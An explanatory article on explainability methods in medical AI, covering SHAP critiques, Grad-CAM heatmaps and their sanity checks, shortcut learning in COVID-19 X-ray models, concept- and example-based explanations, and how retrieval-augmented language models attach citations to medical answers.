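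Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in concluding that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed. Fever is irrelevant only in their sense of the word. The model does use it, and for patients who aren't on a ventilator it changes the score by 32 points. SHAP gives fever credit because the calculation includes the order in which fever comes first. The count behind the 10% figure gives equal weight to every conceivable model, however bizarre, so the figure is not an error rate for clinical risk scores. But most clinicians probably would take the longest bar to be the reason for this patient's score, and in these cases they would be wrong.

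The critics have since proposed repairs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to SHAP's use of the model's average prediction to value a set of known inputs, not to Shapley's formula. One alternative gives a set a value of 1 if those inputs alone guarantee the patient's prediction and 0 if they don't. The ventilator then gets 1 and fever gets 0, but the values no longer add up to a number of percentage points. For a risk score, someone also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

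### Disagreement between methods

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being faulty. In model B, SHAP gives lactate +20 because the patient's score is 20 points above the average. A method that measures the model's slope at the patient's lactate value would give a negative number, because the score falls as lactate rises above 4. A hospital that switched from one method to the other would see the lactate bar change direction, even though the model and the patient had not changed.

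Different versions of SHAP also give different results, as the lactate readings and the two background groups showed. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, published an audit of eight versions that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. They kept the models and screen layout the same and changed only the SHAP version that produced the bars. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on cases shown with and without a chart. One of the five datasets was about risks in pregnancy, but the others were about finance, income and fraud.

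None of the eight versions made participants measurably more accurate than they were without an explanation, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Participants' confidence did rise, and with the version that fills in missing inputs from similar cases, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those with no explanation. Participants found charts that used an artificial reference of all zeros the most confusing.

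The audit also included the usual technical measures of a good explanation, such as how quickly the model loses certainty when the software removes the inputs with the longest bars. The versions that did well on these measures were not the ones participants found clearer. Participants were less confident when the explanation concentrated the credit on a few inputs, although designers often assume this makes a chart easier to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias when confidence rises but accuracy doesn't. Their worry is reasonable, but greater confidence alone doesn't prove that people followed the model when it was wrong.

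### Finding faults in a model

The best argument for SHAP is that it can help developers and medical experts find a bad model before it reaches patients. With independent filling, an input that the model never uses gets a value of zero for every patient, so a clear bar for a visit from a priest or an antibiotic order proves that the model uses that input. As model C showed, a value of zero for one patient doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, so developers need to look at many patients before they conclude that it does. If a hospital had seen clinicians' orders near the top of a global SHAP chart for a sepsis model, it would have had good reason to test the model on earlier predictions.

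A prostate cancer case study shows how hard it is to find faults from charts of single patients. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained a tree-based model on American cancer records to predict whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment. They asked five clinicians which inputs should always lower the chance of survival as they increase, and settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. But the model's predicted survival sometimes went up as stage or PSA rose.

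The researchers found these faults with the survey and with partial dependence plots, not with SHAP. A partial dependence plot sets one input to the same value for every patient, averages the predictions and repeats this for each possible value. The researchers then retrained the model so that predicted survival could never rise as any of the nine inputs rose. Its AUROC was 0.77, the same as before.

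Six clinicians then used SHAP charts to compare the constrained and unconstrained models. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw a chart from each model and chose the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two sets of SHAP values were further apart, which Vallon and colleagues take as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. The overall result is less encouraging, especially as the researchers deliberately included many patients whose charts differed a lot. A likely reason is that a chart for one patient shows the effect of one tumour stage, whereas the fault is visible only across several stages.

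SHAP values were more useful to the researchers, who used the distance between two models' values to measure how differently the models treated the same patients. Constrained and unconstrained models still differed on this measure even when they were equally accurate, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference.

### Readable models and the asthma case

A model that people can read makes such faults easier to find and correct. Rich Caruana and colleagues published the best-known example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals tended to send asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive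 care, where treatment saved many of them. Using that rule to send them home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

A neural network was the most accurate of the early models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma, and perhaps other things that nobody would notice. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate risk graphs, one for each input and a limited number for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect was clearly visible in this model, and an expert could remove it without changing the rest.

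A SHAP chart would probably have revealed the asthma effect too, as a bar showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk of every patient who had it. But correcting a black box is harder, because deleting asthma from its inputs may not be enough if the patient's medicines also indicate asthma.

Readable models don't prevent the other misreadings. The asthma graph showed the model accurately, but someone could still have taken it to mean that asthma protects people. Correlated inputs also cause trouble because a weighted sum can split its weight between two identical lactate readings in any proportion and make the same predictions. People also need access to a model to read it. In the March 2026 opinion piece *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt calls Epic's sepsis model a black box. Kamran and colleagues describe it as a form of logistic regression, which is readable, but the model was proprietary.

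There is encouraging but limited evidence that readable models lose little accuracy. Hackstadt writes that recent research has found little or no loss in clinical settings, but doesn't name the studies. Kotter and colleagues reported no loss for their sepsis score. The prostate study is only indirect evidence, because its constrained model was still a large collection of trees, but it shows that a model can be made consistent with medical knowledge without becoming less accurate. When the model's developers forced the same inputs to affect predictions in the opposite direction, accuracy fell.

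A more accurate model may not be more useful to clinicians. The older Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 when the calculation included predictions made after doctors had begun to act, but those predictions are of little use to the doctors. If a black box outperforms a readable model by making better use of clinicians' own orders, a hospital may lose nothing of value by choosing the readable model.

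## Grad-CAM heatmaps: how they are made and what they show

SHAP charts suit tables of patient data better than medical images, because a 224-by-224-pixel image would need a chart with 50,176 bars. Developers of imaging software usually show a heatmap instead, and many make it with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping).

### Feature maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results. The total is high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a bright vertical edge. These totals form a grid called a feature map.

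Each layer contains many patterns, so it produces many feature maps. The next layer takes these maps as its input, so it can respond to combinations of patterns. The network also shrinks the maps along the way. DenseNet-121, a popular network in chest X-ray research, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 1,024 final maps of 7 by 7 cells. One map might have high values where the lung looks unusually white, and another where a rib crosses it. Nobody assigns these meanings, and many maps correspond to nothing a radiologist could name. The last part of the network converts the maps into a score for each diagnosis.

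Grad-CAM normally uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected these to be the best compromise because they respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, but still record where those features are in the image. Many networks discard this position information immediately after that layer.

### From gradients to a heatmap

To make a heatmap for one diagnosis, the software goes through five steps:

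1. It runs the image through the network and saves the last feature maps and the score for the diagnosis, before the conversion to a probability.
2. For every cell of every map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each map. This average is the map's weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
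5. It replaces negative totals with zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and converts the numbers to colours.

The formulas for the weights and the heatmap are:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

- y is the score for the diagnosis.
- Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row i and column j of map k, and ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is its gradient.
- Z is the number of cells in a map.
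- αₖ (alpha) is the weight of map k.
- Σ means adding up over all the cells of one map in the first formula, and over all the maps in the second.

Suppose a network has only two final maps, each with four cells. The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average to a weight of 0.5. Map 2 has a weight of −0.2, so high values in it count against the diagnosis.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
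|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap has one hot cell, with a value of 2. The other three look identical, but only the bottom right one was empty. The top right cell contained evidence against the diagnosis, and in the bottom left cell the evidence for and against cancelled out.

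Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they were testing the method on photographs of everyday objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a region that lowers the score for "cat" probably contains the dog, and keeping such regions made the heatmaps worse at locating the cat. Dropping negative values suits medicine less well, because a region that lowers the score for pneumonia might show signs of heart failure, which a radiologist would want to know about.

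Averaging the gradients also loses information. If the gradients for map 1 had been 0 in the two left cells and 1 in the two right cells, the weight would still be 0.5 and the heatmap would be the same. All of its heat would still come from map 1's top left value, even though a small change in that value would not affect the score.

This second problem doesn't arise in networks such as DenseNet-121, which average each final map and then take a weighted sum of the averages, because all the cells of a map then have the same gradient. In these networks, the totals from step 4 add up to the score, apart from a constant, much as SHAP values add up to the gap between a patient's score and the average. Removing the negatives changes the sum, from 1 to 2 in the example, so it no longer matches the score in this way.

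The colours in a heatmap show the relative importance of regions within one image and can't be compared between patients. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value appears in the deepest red. An X-ray with a 2% predicted probability of pneumonia can therefore have a heatmap as red as one with a 98% probability.

Grad-CAM became popular partly because it is convenient. It works with almost any convolutional network without retraining. An earlier method, CAM, worked only with networks whose final layers had a particular structure, and altering one network to fit raised its error rate on photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM is also quick, because it needs just one run of the network and a partial run backwards to get the gradients. Methods that blank out one region of the image at a time need a separate run for each region.

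### A coarse grid

When a 224-pixel image ends in a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide, which is wider than any lung nodule, since nodules are by definition at most 3 cm. The heatmap looks smooth and more precise on the screen only because the software blends the colours of neighbouring cells when it enlarges the grid. Larger images or other networks give finer grids, and the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used ended in 14 by 14 cells.

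Each convolution combines values from neighbouring cells, so after dozens of layers a value in the final grid can depend on a large part of the image. A red cell shows a feature's position in the final grid, which is usually, but not always, close to the pixels that produced the feature.

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that gives every pixel its own value. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, can show a cat's stripes where Grad-CAM shows only a blob over the cat.

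### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and in every layer a process called attention updates each list with information from all the others.

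A developer can still apply Grad-CAM by arranging the lists in a grid and treating the first number in every list as one map, the second as another, and so on. The grid is finer than DenseNet-121's, but its positions correspond less reliably to places on the film, because after several layers of attention, the list for a patch in the lower right lung may hold information from the opposite corner.

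Choosing the layer also takes more care. Many transformers calculate the score from an extra list that belongs to no patch. The patches' final lists then don't affect the score, so their gradients are all zero and the heatmap is blank. The developer has to use an earlier layer, and different layers can give different heatmaps.

Another option is to change the transformer itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a transformer designed so that its output can be explained patch by patch.

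### Scrambling the network

A heatmap may look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. The detector had not learned to recognise anything, but its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps that researchers were using to explain networks.

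Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test: make a heatmap, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and make the heatmap again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the heatmap barely changes, it didn't reflect that learning. They randomized one layer after another, starting at the output, in a large network for everyday photographs and in smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

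Grad-CAM passed the first test because its heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM also passed a second test, in which the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels.

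Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later accounts suggest. One measure, structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. By that measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps from the large network stayed about as similar to the original heatmaps as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because coarse, smooth blobs look alike.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images labelled for collapsed lung and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. To account for similar-looking heatmaps, they passed a method only if scrambling changed its heatmap at least as much as switching to a different X-ray typically did. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. Of the eight methods tested, five failed for collapsed lung and two for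 pneumonia.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed this time, so whether a method passes depends on the images and the threshold researchers set. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this with artificial images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked clearly different when the network was random. In a picture with only one object, almost any heatmap may fall on that object, even if the network has learned nothing.

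If a method fails the test, that is a good reason to reject it for that type of image. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, so even a method that always highlighted the least important region could pass. HiT's developers scrambled its weights, found little similarity between the old and new heatmaps, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees, which the test cannot show.

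Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice, from different random starting points, and compared the heatmaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structural similarity of the two sets of Grad-CAM heatmaps was above 0.5 for pneumonia but below 0.5 for collapsed lung. A radiologist could therefore see the highlighted region move after a routine software update, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. Two equally accurate networks may actually rely on different regions, so the change isn't necessarily a flaw in Grad-CAM.

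Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, compared heatmap methods on two tasks: finding foreign objects such as buttons on chest X-rays, and finding a structure that shouldn't be visible in certain heart scans. They combined all these challenges, scrambling the networks, retraining them and changing their design. The most successful method was NormGrad, which multiplies feature maps and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The hottest point of its heatmap was on the target in 86% of the X-rays and 78% of the heart scans. By default, though, the researchers made each heatmap for the correct label, which a clinician wouldn't know in advance, even when the network had chosen the wrong one.

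### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can mark where a disease is visible, so researchers often check whether a heatmap highlights the same area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the largest early comparison, tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own to show how closely experts agree.

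The researchers used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the proportion of cases in which the hottest point lies inside the outline. A hit is easier to achieve than a high overlap, and one heatmap in the study scored a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, but it was about a quarter worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hits. It did worst on abnormalities that were small, irregular or in several places, and better when the network's confidence was higher. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung).

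The comparison was not entirely even, because the radiologists knew which abnormalities were present before they drew anything, whereas the network had to detect them. To compensate, Saporta and colleagues left out the abnormalities that the network had missed.

A network can also be accurate without producing accurate heatmaps. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

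In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) reused the same outlines with a newer network and a different kind of model. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its heatmap displays these 64 scores, with evidence for the diagnosis in red and evidence against it in blue. Because no information passes between the squares, the heatmap is faithful by design. For the ten findings, the model's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type, though it was worse at detecting pneumonia.

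| Hit rate | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Consolidation | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The figures for collapsed lung are very uncertain because there were few cases, and Grad-CAM's true hit rate for that finding could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Grad-CAM also had the higher overlap when the network correctly detected an abnormality, but the patch model did better once the calculation included missed abnormalities and false alarms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the lesion 41% of the time, which is similar to the average for chest X-rays.

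Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines from their training and validation images into one fixed shape and used it as the "heatmap" for every patient. Grad-CAM was no better than this shape at locating collapsed lung, and it was worse at locating pneumonia. Networks the researchers had trained specifically to outline or box abnormalities were clearly better than all eight heatmap methods, so such a network is a better choice for a hospital that wants software to show where a disease is.

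Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match with the outlines could come from either the network or the heatmap, so these results alone don't show that Grad-CAM describes networks badly. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a perfectly faithful heatmap will highlight the drain and miss the outline.

Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary network that detects fractures from the letter "R" on the film. One heatmap method always highlights the letter. Another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits a fracture by chance. The second method would score higher for locating fractures, although only the first shows what the network uses.

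An enlarged heart poses the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but a network may need only the edges to judge its size. Grad-CAM's hit rate of 0.38 for this finding may therefore reflect a network that measures the heart in a sensible way.

Testing heatmaps on the network itself avoids this problem but creates others. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranked highest, then gradually restored the rest and recorded how quickly the network's original prediction returned. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for restoring parts in random order. The researchers advised caution with the measure, partly because it disagreed with their visual impression that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were focused and easy to explain. That is a weak reason, because a plausible heatmap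 isn't necessarily faithful to how the network made its prediction. Their stronger reasons were that a related measure gave different results and that a partly restored X-ray is unlike anything in the training data.

### Plausible heatmaps in recent papers

Despite a decade of such tests, medical papers still often present a few sensible-looking heatmaps as evidence that a network works properly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one formally measured its quality.

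More papers now include measurements, though the conclusions don't always follow from them. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes a close match between Grad-CAM heatmaps and known signs of cancer in tissue images, and calls it "compelling evidence" that the network has learned real disease patterns. But the average overlap score between the heatmaps and the experts' outlines was only 0.08. Two regions of equal size with that score would share about 15% of their area. The paper attributes the poor overlap to the coarseness of Grad-CAM. That may be right, but heatmaps that coarse can't rule out the possibility that the network is relying on shortcuts.

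The heatmaps in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* matched the outlines much better. On 912 CT images, the overlap was 0.72 and the hottest point was on the lesion 91% of the time. Three radiologists also checked whether the heatmaps marked the tumours, missed anything suspicious or highlighted anything irrelevant. They found only three to five cases with missed or barely highlighted lesions. They read the scans more accurately with the heatmaps, but they had already seen the same scans once. Results like these make it less likely that the network used a crude shortcut elsewhere in the image, but they don't show which property of the tumour it used.

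*PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a chest X-ray model, also had clinicians review the Grad-CAM heatmaps, and describes this part of the work as qualitative. Such reviews measure only plausibility. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists highly rated Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original scrambling test.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep plausibility and faithfulness separate. The researchers trained three networks to sort white blood cells into types, including the immature cells seen in leukaemia. The combined system was about 99% accurate on patients from the original dataset and 94% accurate on images from another source. The researchers state that they did not interpret their Grad-CAM examples as causal explanations. They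 are right not to, because a heatmap over a cell's nucleus doesn't prove that the nucleus determined the result. In their review of related work, however, they write that the heatmaps allow them to verify that the system relies on biologically relevant features rather than the background. Heatmaps can support that claim only if they are faithful, and looking at examples can't establish that they are.

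### Where and why

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which part of the image influenced the network's classification. If the heatmap exactly covers a lung nodule classified as malignant, the network may have responded to the nodule's size, its spiky edge (which often indicates cancer), or a metal marker that a surgeon placed there before an operation.

A finer grid can separate the marker from the nodule if they are far enough apart to fall into different cells, but it can't separate properties of the same spot, such as size, edge and density. MedicalPatchNet also has this limitation. Wienholt and colleagues point out that its heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which visual feature within a square provided it, and that the calculation inside each square remains a black box.

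Some reasons for a network's output have no specific location in the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on mammograms from one manufacturer learned features of that manufacturer's images and did worse on images from other machines. A difference in contrast or texture affects the whole image. Wienholt and colleagues expect such a bias to spread the heat fairly evenly, so that nobody could identify the cause from the heatmap.

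### Finding shortcuts

Heatmaps are more useful for showing that a network relied on the wrong features than for confirming that it relied on the right ones. The best-known example comes from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) suspected a problem with the training data. The X-rays with COVID-19 typically came from one collection and those without it from another, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the collection. In a University of Washington Allen School news article (2021), Janizek describes this as learning "to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

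The researchers built a network similar to those in dozens of published studies, then trained many variations of it. They examined hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did worse on X-rays from new sources, which showed that there was a problem but did not identify its cause.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two collections. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the COVID-19 images. The edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart were important too, although radiologists don't normally look there for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions reflect differences in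 how staff positioned the patients.

When a heatmap highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray, the location is enough to show that the feature is irrelevant, because the letter is far from the lungs and everyone agrees that it has nothing to do with the disease. The same is partly true of chest drains. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray on which the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM, two of its variants and MedicalPatchNet all highlighted the drain, and MedicalPatchNet traced its course most clearly.

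Coarse heatmaps can miss a shortcut that finer ones reveal. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with a method that gives each pixel its own value. The Grad-CAM heatmaps consistently covered clinically relevant areas, such as the lower lungs. The finer heatmaps highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might not have suspected a shortcut.

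The finer heatmap can still be wrong. Wires and letters have sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues found that some pixel-level methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned. The developer should therefore test a suspicious heatmap by removing the letter from the film, or pasting it onto an X-ray from the other collection, and checking whether the score changes. If it does, the network depends on the letter, regardless of how the heatmap looks.

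Developers and hospital safety teams are best placed to do this work because they can compare hundreds of heatmaps. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight a letter on one image can't tell whether it matters, but should still report it.

### Concepts

Other methods are designed to show what the network detected as well as where. Concept-based explanations use terms radiologists already know, such as the spiky edge of a nodule. A prominent example is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

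To test whether a network responds to spiky edges, researchers collect images of nodules that have them and a control set of images that don't. They run both sets through the network, record the values in one of its layers, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets of values. The classifier gives them a direction in the layer, and moving an image's values in that direction makes them more like those of the spiky nodules. The researchers then take other images of malignant nodules and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise each image's cancer score. If it would for 82 out of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.82.

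This method addresses the question a heatmap leaves open, but for a group of images rather than one patient. A high score shows that the network is sensitive to the concept, not that the concept decided any particular diagnosis. The score also depends on the examples. If most of the spiky nodules came from one scanner, the direction may represent the scanner rather than the spikiness. A random direction can also produce a high score, so researchers need to compare the result with scores for meaningless concepts.

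TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, and few people would have thought of the style of a letter. A related method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping those that the network represents in similar ways. An expert still has to decide what the segments in each group have in common, so the interpretation again depends on what seems plausible to a person.

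*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* considers concept-based methods among the closest to clinical reasoning, but describes them as promising rather than mature. They are better suited to checking a network before a hospital buys it than to explaining a result during a clinic.

Developers can also build the concepts into the network, so that it first measures named features, such as shape and texture, and then uses them to make a diagnosis. A radiologist could check each measurement. Arun and colleagues warn that such a network is only as good as the features its developers choose.

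### Examples

Example-based explanations show the radiologist other images instead of naming a feature. The simplest version retrieves past cases that the network represents in a similar way. If nine of the ten most similar nodules turned out to be cancer, that is useful, provided the past patients resemble this one. But the network may not measure similarity the way a radiologist would. It may represent two X-rays similarly because both show the same kind of nodule or because both came from the same machine, and the radiologist can't tell which from the pictures alone. The emergency doctors in the Toronto interviews also had no time to study past cases.

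A counterfactual image shows how a patient's scan would have to change for the network to give a different result. A mammogram classified as high-risk, for example, might be redrawn with a smaller, smoother lesion and classified as low-risk. Because the radiologist can compare the two images, this could in principle come closer than any heatmap to showing what the network responded to. But another model has to generate the altered image, and it may change several things at once. If the lesion becomes both smaller and smoother, the radiologist can't tell which change affected the result. The altered image may also look unlike any real breast.

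During training, a prototype network learns a set of typical image regions, called prototypes, for each diagnosis. It then classifies a new image by how closely the image's regions resemble these prototypes, so the comparison shown on the screen is part of the calculation and not reconstructed afterwards. The radiologist can see that a region resembles a prototype of cancer, but not in what way the two are alike.

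Prototype networks have also been hard to apply to chest X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues trained two of them, ProtoPNet and PIPNet, on the same 14 labels as their own model. ProtoPNet did little better than chance, and PIPNet made meaningful predictions for only a few labels. With the default settings the researchers used, neither network was accurate enough for its explanations to be worth comparing with Grad-CAM's, though careful tuning might have produced better results.

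## How language models attach sources to medical answers

Unlike a SHAP chart or a heatmap, a reference in a language model's answer points to a document outside the model. The software may search for that document before the model writes the answer, afterwards or not at all, and this largely determines whether the document had any influence on the answer.

### From a question to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, developers prepare the sources before a doctor types a question. They choose a library of documents, such as journal articles and guidelines, and split each document into short passages. A program then converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.

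The splitting can also separate related information. If a guideline names an antibiotic in a heading and gives the dose for kidney failure two paragraphs later, the dose may end up in a passage that never mentions the drug.

When the doctor asks which antibiotic to give, the software goes through these steps:

1. It converts the question into a vector.
2. It compares this vector with those of the passages and ranks the passages by similarity.
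3. It numbers the top passages and gives them to the language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and puts a passage's number after each statement that the passage is meant to support. The software turns the numbers into links.

The usual measure in the second step is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (3, 4), a passage on treating pneumonia is (4, 3), and a passage on pneumonia vaccines is (5, 0). The treatment passage scores 24/25 = 0.96 and the vaccine passage scores 15/25 = 0.60, so the treatment passage ranks higher.

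In the last step, the model produces a citation number the same way it produces a word, by predicting what comes next. It can also write something it learned in training and put a citation number after it. This basic design does not guarantee that the statement matches the cited passage.

A tool also can't retrieve a document that isn't in its library, so companies buy access to journals. OpenEvidence has a licensing deal with the JAMA Network, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. In November, ACP and OpenEvidence (2026) announced another deal, covering the American College of Physicians' guidance and its journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

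The search is often the weakest step. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage separately for 200 questions, half from patients and half modeled on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a widely used search program picked 16 passages from sources that included research papers, guidelines and textbooks. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements a correct answer had to contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and all 16 together covered a third of the essential statements.

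The two language models in the study, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, wrote slightly less accurate and less complete answers with the passages than without them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text. But the 22% figure measures the search program, so a better model given the same passages would have had to fill the same gaps from its training. Kim and colleagues got better results by rewriting the question before the search and removing irrelevant passages, which together raised Llama's accuracy by 12% on one set of multiple-choice questions.

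### When later trials overturn a practice

Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether the passage is right. Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, explains in Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* how relying on this measure can favour a treatment that doctors should have abandoned.

For years, cardiologists treated stable angina, predictable chest pain on exertion, by opening the narrowed artery with a stent. Then a large trial, COURAGE, found that adding a stent to drug treatment did not prevent deaths or heart attacks, and a later trial, ISCHEMIA, strengthened the case against routine stenting. But in the first years after COURAGE, most papers on the subject still supported stents.

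Suppose the library contains 40 older papers in favour of stents and four newer ones against, and all 44 match the question equally well. If the software picks 16 at random, it will find one or two of the newer papers on average, with a 15% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the model would write a confident answer in favour of stents, citing 16 real papers. A doctor who checked every reference would find that each one supported the answer.

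Even if the search finds both sides, the model may blend them into one answer instead of reporting the disagreement. Knapp cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents reduced the accuracy of retrieval-augmented answers by up to 20%. Knapp suggests giving more weight to recent papers, strong study designs and reliable sources. Knapp didn't test any commercial tools, and some may already do this. Clinicians who don't know whether their tool does can check the dates of the sources it cites. If an answer cites nothing from the past two years on a subject where practice is changing, the search may have missed recent research.

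### Citing from memory and citing afterwards

A language model can also produce references without searching. It was trained on so many references that it can write a convincing author, title and journal for almost any medical statement, and sometimes the paper doesn't exist. Retrieval largely prevents this error because the links lead to documents in the library. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted the papers it cited.

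In a third design, the model writes its answer first, and the system then searches for a source for each statement. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with citing during writing, using four collections of questions and claims, none of them specifically clinical. Nearly all the methods ran on the same small Llama model.

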